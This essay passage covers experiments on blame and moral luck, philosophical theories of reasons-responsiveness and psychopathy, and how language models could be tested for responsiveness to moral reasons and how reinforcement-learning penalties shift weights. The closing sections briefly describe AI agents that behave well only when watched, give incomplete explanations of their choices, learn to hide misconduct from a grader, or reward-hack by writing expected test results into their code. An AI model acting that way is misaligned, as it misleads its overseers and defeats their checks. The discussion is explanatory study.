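Cushman and colleagues suggest that it makes sense to "teach a lesson" to someone who harms you by accident, but only if she can do something about it next time. In the game, the players were anonymous and played only once, so there was no next time. A Player 1 who rolled the fair die and got a selfish result had also tried to share, so a penalty might teach her not to try. Cushman and colleagues reply that people bring into the laboratory a habit that is useful elsewhere, among people who meet again. They add that judging by results may protect people from those who lie about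 their intentions.

The game also makes it harder to explain the whole effect as a failure to compare cases, which Kneer and Machery's result might suggest. Player 2 wrote down in advance how he would respond to every combination of die and result, so he had the lucky and unlucky versions of the same choice on one sheet, and he still treated them differently. Unlike people judging a story, though, he stood to lose money.

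*To Punish or to Leave* (Martin and Cushman, 2015) used the same approach for a more direct test, comparing punishing a partner with leaving her. Its 117 participants, nearly all students, played with $4 and two dice. The selfish die gave the roller everything two times out of three and split the money evenly the rest of the time, and the fair die did the reverse. Some of the other players could add or subtract up to $2, with a one in twelve chance that the change would take effect. Others could only decide whether to play a second round with the same roller or switch to a new one.

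| What players responded to | Punishing or rewarding (31 players) | Staying or leaving (31 players) |
|---|---|---|
| The roller's choice of die | 14 | 24 |
| The result of the roll | 14 | 8 |
| Neither | 12 | 3 |

Some players responded to both, so the columns add up to more than 31. People who could leave based their decision almost entirely on the choice of die, which makes sense if they wanted to predict how the roller would behave next time. People who could punish gave the result of the roll as much weight as the choice.

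Whether the difference is statistically significant depends on which responses are counted. Among players who responded to at least one of the two, 74 percent of the punishers and 29 percent of the leavers took account of the result, a gap that is unlikely to be chance. When everyone is counted, the figures are 45 and 26 percent, and in so small a group that gap could easily be chance (p = 0.18). The difference becomes significant again when Martin and Cushman add the rollers' answers about what they would have done in the other role. Nine of the twelve people who responded to neither gave the full $2 every time, and one of them explained that it cost nothing to be generous.

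Two details of this study seem hard to explain on the teaching hypothesis. First, in an earlier version, people who could punish were going to play a second round with the same partner, so teaching a lesson might have benefited them. Almost none of them punished or rewarded, and they said afterwards that they feared retaliation. Second, only 5 of 28 rollers chose the fair die when they faced a possible fine, compared with 14 of 27 when their partner could leave. The fines were small and rare, so this is weak evidence about punishment in general. But it suggests that the threat of leaving can also change how people behave. If so, it isn't obvious why only punishment should take account of accidents.

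Other research fits the hypothesis better. Martin and Cushman cite an experiment by Krasnow and colleagues in which people who punished a partner for cheating tended to cooperate with that partner again, and trusted him as much as they trusted someone who had never cheated. People who did not punish tended to avoid him. We would expect this if people punish partners they hope to reform and drop the ones they have given up on.

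### The doctor who had a choice

According to the teaching hypothesis, control matters because only controllable behaviour can change. *Why we forgive what can't be controlled* (Martin and Cushman, 2016) tested this with stories in which more control goes along with better intentions.

In one of them, a doctor is treating a patient with hearing problems. Option A has a 66 percent chance of a full recovery, and Option B has a 33 percent chance. The doctor can publish a prestigious paper if the patient fails to recover, so he has a selfish reason to prefer B. He uses A, and the patient doesn't recover. Some participants read that he chose A, while others read that he had to use it because the patient turned out to be allergic to a medicine that B required.

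People wanted more punishment for the doctor who had a choice, even though he had passed up a chance to profit from his patient's misfortune and nobody knows what the other doctor would have done. In the first experiment, with 731 people recruited online, the average punishment rating across four stories of this kind was 2.93 for agents with a choice and 2.43 for those without one, on a scale from 1 (no punishment) to 9 (extreme punishment). That is a small difference between two low scores, but it appeared in all four experiments where Martin and Cushman asked about punishment.

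The researchers also looked for the reason. Participants said that the agent with a choice had done more to cause the bad result (3.64 against 2.93 on another nine-point scale), but when asked to choose between good and bad intentions, they credited him with better ones. Perhaps they imagined that the patient would have recovered under the other treatment. The researchers tested this by replacing Option B with a placebo that could not have worked, and people still gave the doctor with a choice slightly more punishment.

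The last experiment had 857 participants. Half rated how much punishment the agent deserved, and the other half rated his moral character from 1 (great) to 9 (horrible). Having a choice raised the agent's punishment rating from 2.18 to 2.53, even though it also improved his character rating from 3.99 to 3.23.

This result is a problem for both the theory that people punish according to desert and the teaching hypothesis. The doctor chose the better treatment, so he did nothing to deserve a penalty, and the only thing he could have done differently was choose a worse treatment. Martin and Cushman can again say that the habit of punishing people for controllable harm has spread to a case where it makes no sense, and they may well be right. But a hypothesis that predicts punishment where it would teach, and attributes punishment where it would not to a misapplied habit, needs some independent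 evidence about what penalties teach.

*The Adaptive Logic of Moral Luck*, Justin Martin's 2018 doctoral dissertation, offers some indirect support by comparing victims with onlookers. A victim benefits directly from changing a wrongdoer's behaviour, so he should need no outside encouragement to punish. An onlooker benefits less. In both games and stories, Martin found that people pressured onlookers to punish by punishing those who didn't, but did not put the same pressure on victims.

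### Do penalties for accidents teach anything?

The most direct test would penalise some people for what they meant to do and others for what happened, and see who learns faster. Cushman planned to run this test with dice and darts in a research project that ran from 2012 to 2014. The project's closing report on Grantome describes the studies of punishment, character and choosing partners, but gives no result for the learning test, and none seems to have been published.

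People may learn from penalties for outcomes even when each outcome is partly luck. Someone who reads messages while driving will crash more often than someone who doesn't. If every crash brings a penalty, careless drivers are penalized more over the years, and nobody has to find out what they were thinking. But this works only if people get enough tries. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Should We Base Moral Judgments on Intentions or Outcomes?* makes this point with the Cuban Missile Crisis. Nuclear war didn't happen, so judging the leaders only by results would excuse them however large a risk they took, and the crisis can't be repeated enough times for them to learn from the average result.

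What people learn from a penalty also depends on how they interpret it. In a model by Radkani, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2025), observers who see an authority punish someone treat the punishment as evidence of both how wrong the act was and the authority's motives. An observer who trusts a headteacher may see a pupil suspended and conclude that the pupil did something serious. Another, who already suspects the headteacher of bias, may only become more convinced of it. The same punishment can therefore increase their disagreement.

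Some people don't change even when they know what the penalty is for. In a 2025 study by Philip Jean-Richard-dit-Bressel and colleagues, people played a computer game where they earned points by clicking on planets, one of which tended to bring pirates who stole their points. Some players worked this out and avoided that planet. Others changed their behaviour only after the researchers explained the connection. A third group kept clicking on that planet even after the explanation.

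This game was about points, so it cannot show how people respond to moral reproach. But it suggests one reason why reproach normally comes with words. A person who suffers a loss may not know which of his actions led to it, and may learn only once someone tells him. The players who kept losing points after the explanation are a harder problem for the idea that people blame others according to how well they learn from penalties. If that idea were right, people should blame such players less.

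In ordinary life, people often blame more harshly those who have failed to learn from blame. Courts, for example, tend to sentence repeat offenders, whom earlier penalties have failed to change, more harshly than first offenders. The hypothesis that people blame those who can learn from it becomes hard to refute if we explain this by saying that a slow learner needs a stronger lesson, because heavy punishment would then confirm the hypothesis whether or not the wrongdoer learns easily.

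### Carelessness, revenge and choosing partners

One rival explanation is that people punish bad luck because they take it as a sign of carelessness. When they hear that children were hiding in the leaves, they may decide that the driver should have checked. They are then blaming her for something she could control, which is much less puzzling. *Moral luck and the roles of outcome and negligence in moral judgments* (Nobes, Panagiotaki and Martin, 2023) investigated this in two experiments, the first with 300 people. Martin had worked with Cushman on the dice game and the doctor stories.

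Carelessness cannot explain everything. Rolling a die involves no negligence, and a player who picked the fair die had done nothing careless. If people had thought the doctor with a choice was careless, they should also have rated his character worse, but they rated it better. However, the games and stories gave people the exact odds, which they hardly ever have in real life. When a toddler falls from a window, nobody knows how likely that was, and people will suspect that someone wasn't watching. I think such suspicions of negligence probably explain a good deal of everyday blame for accidents. This is compatible with the teaching hypothesis, because people can learn to avoid carelessness.

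A different objection is that people who punish aren't trying to teach anyone. Kevin Carlsmith, John Darley and Paul Robinson asked people to set sentences for imaginary crimes. They varied how serious the crime was, along with factors that should matter for deterrence, such as how hard it was to detect, since a crime that usually goes undetected needs a heavier penalty to deter people. The sentences mostly followed seriousness. People seemed to be giving offenders what they deserved, even if many of them would have said they believed in deterrence.

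Martin and Cushman accept that people punish largely from retributive motives. They suggest two reasons why the urge for retribution might still deter people better than a deliberate effort to deter them. First, someone acting on the urge doesn't have to work out what effect each punishment will have. Second, the urge is harder to exploit. Suppose a man responds to every reproach by stubbornly carrying on. If his neighbour only wanted to change him, she would eventually give up. If she is angry and wants retribution, his stubbornness won't stop her, so he has less reason to try it.

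This argument is clever, but it weakens the link between blame and learning in individual cases. If it is right, we would expect people to keep punishing those who refuse to learn, since the urge to punish is effective partly because it persists whether or not the punishment is working. The torturer whom nobody can reform was a counterexample to Schlick's account of responsibility, but punishing him is roughly what we would expect on Cushman's account of where punishment comes from.

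Others think researchers have overstated the importance of punishment. According to *Ostracism and fines in a public goods game with accidental contributions*, Nicolas Baumard argues that costly punishment is extremely rare in the hunter-gatherer societies that best represent how humans evolved. He thinks people there mostly avoided cheats. Avoidance takes little effort and prevents further harm from the same person. Baumard thinks choosing partners is enough to explain human cooperation.

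Gibson (2026) argues that judgments of moral responsibility evolved largely to help people choose whom to cooperate with. On this account, intentions became central to these judgments because they help predict how a partner will behave. A hunting partner who drops the spear once may be a good partner tomorrow, while one who tried to steal the meat and failed will probably try again. The behavior of players who could leave their partner in the 2015 game fits this account.

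Gibson's account fits less well with the players who punished, since they gave the result of the roll as much weight as the choice of die. Perhaps "blame" covers two habits with different histories, one for deciding whom to trust and another for getting people to behave. Humans may have needed the two at different times. *The Evolutionary Roots of Moral Responsibility* (Fischborn, 2023) builds on Michael Tomasello's theory that morality developed in two steps, first between partners who depended on each other and later in larger groups with shared norms. *Mental states* (Kupfer, 2026) reviews the research and concludes that how much people care about intentions varies with the kind of judgment, their relationship to the wrongdoer, and their culture. It suggests that this flexibility is itself an adaptation.

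All these accounts share the weakness that nobody can observe how blame evolved. A pattern in how American students respond to a die roll is some evidence about what punishment does for people now, but much weaker evidence about what it did for their ancestors.

### From the origin of blame to its justification

The experiments support a fairly modest version of the claim that blame depends on whether people can learn from it. People give more weight to results when they punish than when they judge character, and they are somewhat more lenient when the person had no choice. Both findings are consistent with the idea that teaching has shaped how people blame. But there is little evidence that people adjust blame to whether a particular wrongdoer can learn. They punish a doctor who has nothing to learn, and they base sentences mostly on how serious the crime was. Leniency towards people who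 had no choice also fits the view that blame depends on what people deserve, so it isn't evidence for one view over the other.

Even if the stronger version were true, and humans blame one another only because their ancestors' blame taught people to behave, this would not justify blame. A taste for sugar helped people survive when food was scarce, but that is no reason to eat cake now. Similarly, blame may have worked in small groups where people met repeatedly, but it may work badly in a city or online.

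Martin and Cushman say that evolution favours punishment when it changes other people's behaviour in ways that improve the punisher's own fitness, roughly his chances of surviving and having descendants. A bully who frightens his neighbours into giving him their food meets that description. So evolution need not have favoured punishment that educates people for the good of society, as Schlick wanted, or blame that makes them better at recognising moral reasons, as Vargas wants.

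Cushman doesn't treat his explanation as a defence of the practice. In the Harvard Gazette's *What really matters* (2009), he says ordinary people and policymakers would benefit from noticing that they punish accidents and asking whether it might be fairer to focus on intent. An unflattering origin also doesn't show that blame is never fitting. People may be able to count because it helped their ancestors keep track of food and enemies, but whether a count is correct depends on what is being counted. Similarly, even if a woman's anger at a driver comes from an ancient habit of teaching others a lesson, whether it is fitting depends on facts such as whether he was looking at his phone.

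## What does it take to respond to moral reasons, and do AI systems do it?

The driver who read a message at the wheel had a good reason to put his phone away, since he might hit someone. Blaming him seems fitting partly because he could see that reason and act on it, an ability the toddler lacked. Philosophers disagree about how much of this ability a person needs to be blameworthy and whether the reasons must be moral. The answers matter most for anyone who responds to penalties and little else.

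John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's 1998 book *Responsibility and Control* gives one of the most widely discussed accounts of the ability to guide one's actions in response to reasons, which they call guidance control. The chapter *Moral Responsibility for Actions* starts from the rough idea that people guide an action when it comes from a mechanism that is their own and responds to reasons.

### The mechanism that produced the act

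"Mechanism" here means the process that led to the act, such as ordinary deliberation or an overwhelming craving. Looking at the mechanism helps explain how Jones, in Frankfurt's example, could be responsible even though he could not have acted differently. His own thinking produced the act, and without Black waiting to interfere, different reasons would have led him to a different decision. In *The Free Will Revolution (Continued)*, Fischer (2006) argues that responsibility requires only guidance control, not regulative control, which is the power to choose and do otherwise. If so, people could be responsible even if determinism left each of them with only one possible future.

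The mechanism must be "moderately reasons-responsive". *A Problem for Guidance Control* (Todd and Tognazzini 2008) explains what that involves. The mechanism must first be receptive, which means that the person can recognise reasons through it. The test is whether the person would notice sufficient reason to act differently in other situations where the same kind of mechanism is at work. Someone who buys a $50 ticket to the Los Angeles Philharmonic, for example, would presumably have seen a price of $5 million as a sufficient reason not to buy it. But if the same buyer would have seen no problem with a price of $6 million, and nothing explains this, their way of recognising reasons is too strange to support responsibility. Fischer and Ravizza therefore require that the reasons a person would and would not recognise form an understandable pattern. Some of the recognised reasons must also be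 moral.

The mechanism must also be reactive, which means it can turn a recognised reason into a choice and an action. Fischer and Ravizza require much less here. They ask only for one possible situation in which the person would recognise a sufficient reason to act differently and would act on it. The reason doesn't have to be moral. They defend this standard by claiming that reactivity is "all of a piece", so a mechanism that can react to one reason to do otherwise can react to any.

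A thief on a train hears a passenger on the phone, worrying about her rent. He sees that her need counts against taking her money, but he takes the wallet from her open bag anyway. He would have left it alone if a policeman had been in the carriage. This thief has guidance control because he recognises a sensible range of reasons, including a moral one, and would act on a reason to stop in at least one situation. Someone who can act on one reason to stop can act on any other, so since he would stop for the policeman, he could have stopped for the owner.

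A second thief might be just as afraid of the police but never see other people's needs or pain as reasons. He too takes the wallet when nobody is watching and leaves it when someone is. Fischer and Ravizza would not hold him responsible, because none of the reasons he recognises is moral. The two thieves act alike both when a policeman is there and when none is, so we cannot tell from their response to the threat of arrest which of them is responsible.

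### The man who would leave only in a fire

Alfred Mele thought that Fischer and Ravizza's standard for reactivity was too low. In his example, Fred has such severe agoraphobia that he has not left his house in ten years, despite everything his family has tried. He misses his daughter's wedding. But Fred is even more afraid of fire, and if his house had been burning that day, he would have left and gone to the wedding. That one situation is enough for him to count as reactive. Under their theory, he is therefore morally responsible for staying at home, even though only something as frightening as a fire could have got him out.

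Fischer and Ravizza (2000), in *Replies*, accept that Fred is responsible but deny that he is blameworthy. Being responsible, in their sense, only makes someone an appropriate candidate for reactive attitudes, and people can be responsible for acts that are neither good nor bad. They say that Fred's fear is strong but not irresistible, so he differs from someone who has an irresistible urge or whose brain another person is controlling by electronic stimulation. They add that a theory of blameworthiness could consider how drastic an incentive a person would need.

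The distinction is reasonable, but it means that passing their test isn't enough to make someone blameworthy. Six years later Fischer was more willing to change the test. He said he was open to Mele's suggestion of a stronger reactivity condition, which people as badly afflicted as Fred would not meet. He pictured "spheres of responsiveness", in which reacting only to something in a distant sphere, such as a fire, might not be enough. He didn't say where the boundary should lie, and he said he was unsure what to think about such cases.

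Brink and Nelkin (2013), in *Fairness and the Architecture of Responsibility*, reject the claim behind the low standard, that someone who can act on one reason can act on any. The legal theorist Stephen Morse argues that an addict's cravings are not irresistible, because the addict would resist if someone held a gun to his head. Kant similarly argued that a man who says he cannot control his lust would control it if he faced hanging straight afterwards. Brink and Nelkin reply that resisting in one extreme situation doesn't show that a person can resist in ordinary ones. They would excuse someone who could act differently only under threat of imminent death, though they accept that others might still have to detain him if he is dangerous. They also ask why the same claim wouldn't hold for receptivity, the ability to recognise reasons. Someone who could recognise one moral reason could then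 recognise them all, which Fischer and Ravizza don't believe.

### Blind spots

The standard for receptivity has a gap too. Todd and Tognazzini imagine a man, Tony, who slaps you in the face to amuse a friend. Tony can see that Jessica's pain is a reason not to slap her and that Brian's is a reason not to slap him, but inexplicably he cannot see that your pain is a reason not to slap you. He recognises plenty of moral reasons and sometimes acts on them, so he seems to have guidance control when he slaps you. But it seems unfair to blame him for ignoring a reason that he could not recognise.

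Fischer and Ravizza could say that such a pattern is not understandable and that Tony therefore isn't responsible. But then he would not be responsible for slapping Jessica either, even though he knows why he shouldn't.

Todd and Tognazzini consider the claim that anyone who can recognise one reason of a certain type can recognise every reason of that type. This is plausible. If a friend admitted that he shouldn't have broken a promise to Jim but claimed he couldn't see what was wrong with breaking one to Jill, we would think he was being obstinate. But the claim doesn't rule out blindness to a whole type of reason. Tony might recognise promises, property and everything else as reasons, but not anyone's pain. If pain is the only reason against a particular slap, he still cannot see that he should not do it.

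They conclude that a person must at least be able to recognise the reason that actually counted against the act, and that being good at recognising reasons in general isn't enough.

### Owning the mechanism

Suppose a surgeon secretly operates on a man's brain and gives him a new way of making decisions that responds well to reasons. Fischer and Ravizza think this responsiveness alone does not make him morally responsible for what he does. His history also matters, because the mechanism behind his decisions must be his own, and people make a mechanism their own by taking responsibility for it.

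This mostly happens as children grow up. A boy whose ball breaks a window learns that his choices have effects. He gradually learns that his neighbour has a point when she is cross with him. Fischer lists three conditions. The person must see that his choices make a difference in the world. He must accept that he is a fair target of reactive attitudes, such as resentment, for what he does. This view of himself must be based on the evidence in an appropriate way.

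Michael Bratman objects that the surgeon may have done something terrible and still have created a responsible agent. To show that history matters, Fischer and Ravizza use the example of drunkenness. Two people may be equally out of control at the time of an accident, but if only one chose to get drunk, we hold only that person responsible. They admit that this doesn't prove that history also matters when a person is in control.

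Mele's other example, Phil, is a problem for the second condition. Phil is a philosopher who has decided, after much thought, that determinism is true and that nobody is ever responsible for anything. He still cares about other people and behaves as he always did. Because he does not think he is a fair target of resentment, the theory implies that he is not responsible for what he does. It would be strange if people could escape responsibility by adopting a philosophical theory. In 2000, Fischer and Ravizza accepted this result and compared Phil to a sailor who knows that his rudder is broken and so is passive about where the boat goes. They said that sanctions and incentives could still be appropriate for Phil, but not resentment. By 2006, Fischer was prepared to drop the second condition. Phil, unlike the sailor, sees that his choices make a difference.

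Mele also asked whether a community of beings without emotions could be responsible if they cared about one another's welfare and had beliefs about what they morally ought to do. Fischer and Ravizza replied that this depends on what "responsible" means. If it means being a fitting target of resentment and gratitude, the beings cannot see themselves as responsible in the way the theory requires. They can if it means being a fitting target for judgments of right and wrong, as though each person had a moral ledger. Fischer and Ravizza preferred the first meaning but were not certain it was correct.

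### The competence of the person

R. Jay Wallace grounds responsibility in fairness and focuses on the person's abilities rather than on a mechanism. He argues that it is fair to hold people to a moral demand only if they can grasp moral reasons and control what they do in light of them. Brink and Nelkin build on this, calling the two abilities together normative competence, and they think excuses depend on the person's capacities. If depression leaves a woman too listless to do what she knows she should, we excuse her because her capacities were limited, without first working out which of her mechanisms was operating.

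Brink and Nelkin also want the same kind of standard for recognising reasons and for acting on them. A person who always recognised and acted on sufficient reasons would never do wrong, so requiring that much would excuse every wrongdoer. If one success were enough, Fred would be responsible. They settle on a standard in between, which requires the person to recognise sufficient reasons and act on them regularly. They deliberately leave this vague, but they suggest judging someone by situations like the one she was actually in. If fear kept a woman from doing her duty, we should ask how she would cope with other fears of about the same strength, since what she would do in a burning house would tell us little.

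Responsibility depends on having these capacities, whether or not the person uses them. The first thief may never have returned a wallet, but if he could have acted on what he knew about the owner's rent, he has no excuse. Morse doubts that anyone can distinguish an urge that a person could not resist from one that the person did not resist. Brink and Nelkin reply that it is just as hard to distinguish someone who cannot see that an act is wrong from someone who has not bothered to think about it. Courts already have to make that second distinction. The old English insanity test, the M'Naghten rule, excuses only people who could not tell right from wrong. The American Law Institute's Model Penal Code also excuses people who lack "substantial capacity" to conform their conduct to the law.

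Competent people can also have an excuse. If a gang threatens to hurt a woman's son unless she drives the getaway car, her judgment and self-control may be sound, but she lacks what Brink and Nelkin call a fair opportunity to avoid wrongdoing. They use this idea to explain why both competence and circumstances matter.

Husak (2025), in *Is Fair Opportunity a Comprehensive Theory of Responsibility?*, objects that Brink's theory cannot explain why ignorance of wrongdoing matters. Imagine two equally competent farmers who drain the same pond. Both know that a neighbour relies on the water, but only the first knows that this makes draining it wrong. The second sincerely believes that he may do as he likes on his own land. Their capacities and opportunities could be the same, yet many people would blame the first farmer more. Brink could answer that the second had a fair chance to think harder,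 which would explain why he deserves some blame but not why he seems to deserve less.

### Psychopaths

Some philosophers think that psychopaths resemble the second thief. Psychologists usually assess psychopathy, a clinical category, with the Hare Psychopathy Checklist. In *Are Psychopaths Responsible?*, Sinnott-Armstrong lists superficial charm, pathological lying, manipulativeness and impulsivity among its traits. He adds that psychopaths are few but commit a strikingly large share of serious crime.

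On a common description, a psychopath can plan, weigh consequences and avoid getting caught, but cannot grasp moral considerations or control himself in light of them. According to *Responsibility status of the psychopath*, philosophers disagree about whether such a person can be responsible for his wrongs because some think a general capacity for practical reasoning is enough, while others also require a capacity to respond to moral reasons. Fischer and Ravizza belong to the second group because they require receptivity to some moral reasons, although the reaction they require can be to any reason, moral or not.

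The evidence that psychopaths lack the capacity to respond to moral reasons is mixed. Some of it comes from a test in which people have to distinguish moral rules from conventions. Most people think that hitting a classmate would be wrong even if the teacher allowed it, while talking in class would then be fine. Researchers have reported that psychopaths have trouble making this distinction, and that they have weak empathy and abnormalities in the amygdala, a part of the brain involved in emotional learning. Brink and Nelkin note that a later study cast some doubt on the test result. They suspect that severe psychopathy impairs people's responsiveness to reasons without removing it. They also think psychopathy may be a better excuse in morality than in criminal law, since someone who cannot see why stealing is wrong may still know that it is illegal.

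Psychopaths are also often less prudent than this description suggests. Impulsivity is on the checklist, and some theorists attribute the moral impairment to a general difficulty with learning or self-control. A psychopath who keeps offending despite repeated prison sentences responds poorly to penalties as well as to moral reasons.

Baxter (2017) defends a limited exemption for psychopaths. She argues that they have the facts right but are unresponsive to certain kinds of reasons, because of deficits in empathy and emotional engagement that they did not choose. They are therefore not responsible for failing to act on those reasons. They can still be held responsible when they ignore reasons that they can recognise, which is also the sensible view of Tony.

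Garrath Williams (2017), in *Responsibility, Rationality and Judgment*, doubts that we should blame people less because they are less able to act well. Such people will tend to act badly more often, so the people we most need to hold responsible would count as the least responsible. He also doubts that anyone can measure moral ability with much confidence. A man who grew up among racists may not think of anti-racist arguments by himself, but he might still respond to an appeal to fairness or to someone's suffering. Williams accepts that a few people are so oblivious to reasons that holding them responsible makes no sense. His first point seems to be mainly about whom we need to restrain or confront, and we can have good reason to do either to people who don't deserve blame.

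### What a penalty adds and what blame points to

A penalty gives someone a new, self-interested reason not to act. A thief who steals a wallet, for example, has reason to fear arrest only because there are police. When we blame the thief, we point to a reason that already existed. The wallet's owner needed her rent money whether or not anyone reproached the thief.

Blame and penalties often come together in practice. Brink and Nelkin say that blame typically involves both censure and sanction, and that an open reproach is itself a kind of sanction. Whether a person treats a response as blame or as a penalty depends on which reason they act on afterwards. A thief who gives up stealing because he hates being shouted at has treated blame as a penalty. A fine can also work like blame if it makes someone think about why the rule exists.

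One way to find out is to take the penalty away. If the thief steals again as soon as the police leave, the threat had been stopping him. If he still leaves the wallet alone, he may be responding to the owner's need, or he may just have a habit of never touching wallets. To rule out the habit, we have to change the moral reason as well. Suppose the owner has dropped her wallet on the platform and her train is about to leave. Someone who cares about her need will pick it up and run after her, while someone with only the habit will walk past.

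### Testing a language model

These philosophers were writing about human beings, and we cannot tell from their definitions alone whether any current AI system meets them. But we can use the definitions to work out what to look for in a language model, the kind of model behind chatbots and many AI agents.

A model is easier to test than a person in one respect, because researchers with access to it can give the same weights the same situation many times and change one detail, whereas nobody can rerun the thief's journey with a policeman in the carriage. They need to repeat each version, because many systems choose their words partly at random and may answer differently each time. They also have to decide what counts as the same mechanism. Even if the weights are the same in every run, different instructions can change a model's behaviour so much that a result under one set may be weak evidence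 of how it would behave under another.

Suppose an AI agent handles email for the head of a research group, and a student writes to ask for a signed letter. In one version he would like it at some point this term, and in another he will lose his visa unless he has it by tonight. If the agent gives both messages the same low priority, it has missed a morally relevant fact. Now suppose the visa deadline stays the same, but the student writes less politely or mentions it in the last line instead of the first. If the agent's response changes, it is like the buyer who sees a problem with $5 million but not with $6 million. A good test needs both kinds of change, since an agent that treats every message as urgent would pass the second part, and an agent that reacts to every change of wording might pass the first by luck.

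Researchers have to make a moral judgment about which changes are irrelevant. The student's name should make no difference, but his age might if he is fifteen and alone in a foreign country. When people disagree about whether a fact matters, a model's failure to respond to it is only weak evidence that the model doesn't respond to moral reasons.

A high average score could also hide a blind spot like Tony's. A model might give weight to pain in nearly every case but ignore it when the message is in a particular language, or when its instructions describe the person in pain as an opponent. If it does harm in one of those cases, its good record elsewhere is no evidence that it could have responded to that person's pain. Developers would have to test cases close to the one in which the harm happened.

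### Answers, actions and explanations

A model that correctly answers a question about theft has done something like recognising a moral reason, but it has not yet acted on one. The same model may power an agent that can delete files or move money, and researchers would have to watch what that agent does when finishing its task conflicts with respecting someone's interests. By Fischer and Ravizza's standard, one case in which the agent held back for a sufficient reason would be enough to show that it can act on moral reasons. That standard is doubtful for Fred, and it seems even more doubtful here, because humans may have a general capacity for self-control that works for many kinds of reason, and we have no obvious grounds for assuming that a model does.

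Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but the reasons they write may not be the ones that led to the answer. People have this problem too. Garrath Williams describes someone who interferes in a former lover's life out of spite and passes it off, even to himself, as legitimate concern. With a model, researchers can test a written reason by changing the message. If the agent writes that it put the student first because of his visa, they can remove only the mention of the visa. If the student still comes first, the visa probably did not decide the order, although the agent may have had another reason that was sufficient by itself. Researchers can also add something that should not count, such as a note that the head of the group likes this student. If the note changes the order but the written reasoning never mentions it, the explanation is incomplete at best.

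The same method can test whether an agent responds to moral reasons or only to penalties. Researchers could tell an agent in one run that somebody will check its work, and in another that nobody will. An agent that behaves well only in the first run resembles the thieves on the train. Good behavior in both runs might still reflect only the equivalent of a habit, so researchers should also include a case like the dropped wallet, in which doing the right thing means breaking the usual pattern. For example, an agent trained not to share private addresses might withhold one from an ambulance crew.

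Even a model that passed all of these tests could have learned the answers from its training text, which may well include famous moral dilemmas and many people's opinions about them. New cases are therefore better evidence than old ones. Failures can also mislead, because if a developer has trained a model to refuse certain questions, its refusal doesn't show that it couldn't have answered them. Distinguishing what someone cannot do from what they do not do is an old problem, but with a model, researchers can at least try other wordings to see whether it can answer.

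Behavioural tests of this kind are also poor evidence of ownership. A chatbot can write that it is a fair target for blame or, given different instructions, that it is not. Fischer and Ravizza require an agent's view of itself to be based on evidence in the right way, and a statement that changes on request is weak evidence of such a view. Even if Fischer drops the condition about blame, as he was prepared to do for Phil, an AI agent would still have to see that its choices have effects in the world. An email agent that notices a message has bounced, finds the correct address and resends it is tracking its effects in some sense. But a thermostat also does this in a very simple way, and nobody thinks it has taken responsibility for its effects.

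## What does a penalty change in an AI system?

When an AI system is penalized in training, a program turns a judgment of the system's conduct into a number and uses that number to adjust the weights. The program does this whether or not the system could have understood the complaint. When the owner reproaches the driver, whether he changes depends on what he thinks of the reproach.

Researchers call this kind of training reinforcement learning. The system tries an action, the program scores it, and actions that score well become more likely. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, contrasts this with supervised learning, where the feedback contains the right answer. If an image classifier mistakes a panda for a bear, its training program supplies the label "panda". A reinforcement learner gets only a score and the result of its action, so a low score doesn't identify what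 it should have done instead.

### One penalty, step by step

The simplest update rule for this kind of training is:

change in a weight = step size × score × gradient of the log-probability of the action taken

The step size determines how far a single score can move the weights. For each weight, the gradient is the rate at which the logarithm of the action's probability would rise if that weight rose slightly. A positive score therefore moves the weights in the direction that makes the action more likely, and a negative score moves them the other way.

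Suppose a stranger writes to the research group's email agent and asks for a student's home address. The agent can send the address or ask the head of the group first. Imagine the agent has only two weights, one for each action, and the probability of an action is proportional to *e* raised to the power of its weight. Both weights start at zero, so each action has a probability of 50%. The agent sends the address, and the grader gives it a score of −1. The step size is 1.

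In this small system, the gradient for the weight of the action taken is 1 minus that action's probability, or 0.5. For the other weight, it is minus the other action's probability, or −0.5. Multiplying by the score of −1 lowers the weight for sending to −0.5 and raises the weight for asking to 0.5. The probability of sending the address becomes *e*^−0.5 / (*e*^−0.5 + *e*^0.5), or about 27%. If the agent sends the address again and gets the same penalty, the probability falls to about 8%.

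The agent would have reached 27% without any penalty if it had asked first and the grader had given it +1, because the two weights would have ended up at the same values. Being punished for doing wrong and being praised for doing right are very different experiences for people, but in this agent the penalty and the reward produce the same change.

If the agent can also forward an old email that happens to contain the address, and all three actions start out equally likely, the same penalty for sending the address cuts the probability of that action from 33% to about 16% and raises each of the others to about 42%. Forwarding gains as much as asking permission, even though it also gives the stranger the address. A person who understood why sending the address was wrong would see that the same reason counts against forwarding the email. The agent would need a separate penalty for forwarding,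 or weights that already represent the two actions as similar. Misconduct that the grader cannot see can become more likely in the same way, so penalties may teach a system to hide what it does.

Real models have billions of weights, and each one affects replies to many messages. A penalty for revealing an address may therefore make a model more careful with medical records, or make it refuse to give the address of a public library. Developers change the weights in small steps and average over many examples. They also often compare each reply's score with the scores of similar attempts, so a below-average score works like a penalty. When the program gives a whole reply a single score, a penalty can also make harmless parts of the reply, such as the greeting, less likely.

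The effect also depends on how likely the model was to take the action beforehand. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes experiments that vary this probability. Before the reward training, the researchers taught some models to produce a chosen quotation 20% of the time and random lines of film dialogue otherwise. The starting probability matters because the update rule works only on actions the system takes. If an agent would ask permission once in a million attempts, it may never ask during training and so never be rewarded for asking, whereas a person who has never asked permission can start because someone explained why they should.

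### What the grader scores

The update rule uses the score, which can differ from the harm. With chatbots, several steps usually separate the two. As *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) explains, developers use people's judgments of responses to train a second program, called a reward model, which scores the main model's responses in further training. The reward model predicts how those people would judge a reply, and they may not know whether the reply is true or what would happen if somebody acted on it. If they tend to prefer confident answers and can't check the facts, a confident mistake may score better than an honest "I don't know".

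Researchers call it reward hacking when a system earns a high score in a way the developer did not want. For example, a coding system might write the expected test results into its program instead of solving the problem. *Defining and characterizing reward gaming* warns that a learned stand-in for the real goal may overlook side effects, so a system that scores very well on the stand-in can still do damage.

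An agent can learn to do the wrong thing even when its score counts the harm correctly. *Moral reinforcement learning using actual causation* (Herlau, 2022) gives the example of an agent called Albert, who can camp at a safe site for 10 points or at an unsafe one, which is easier to reach, for 20. Camping at the unsafe site burns down the forest, and Albert loses 100 points if the forest burns. But a pyromaniac will always burn it down, whatever Albert does. Albert therefore scores −90 if he camps safely and −80 if he doesn't, so an agent that maximises its score learns to start the fire.

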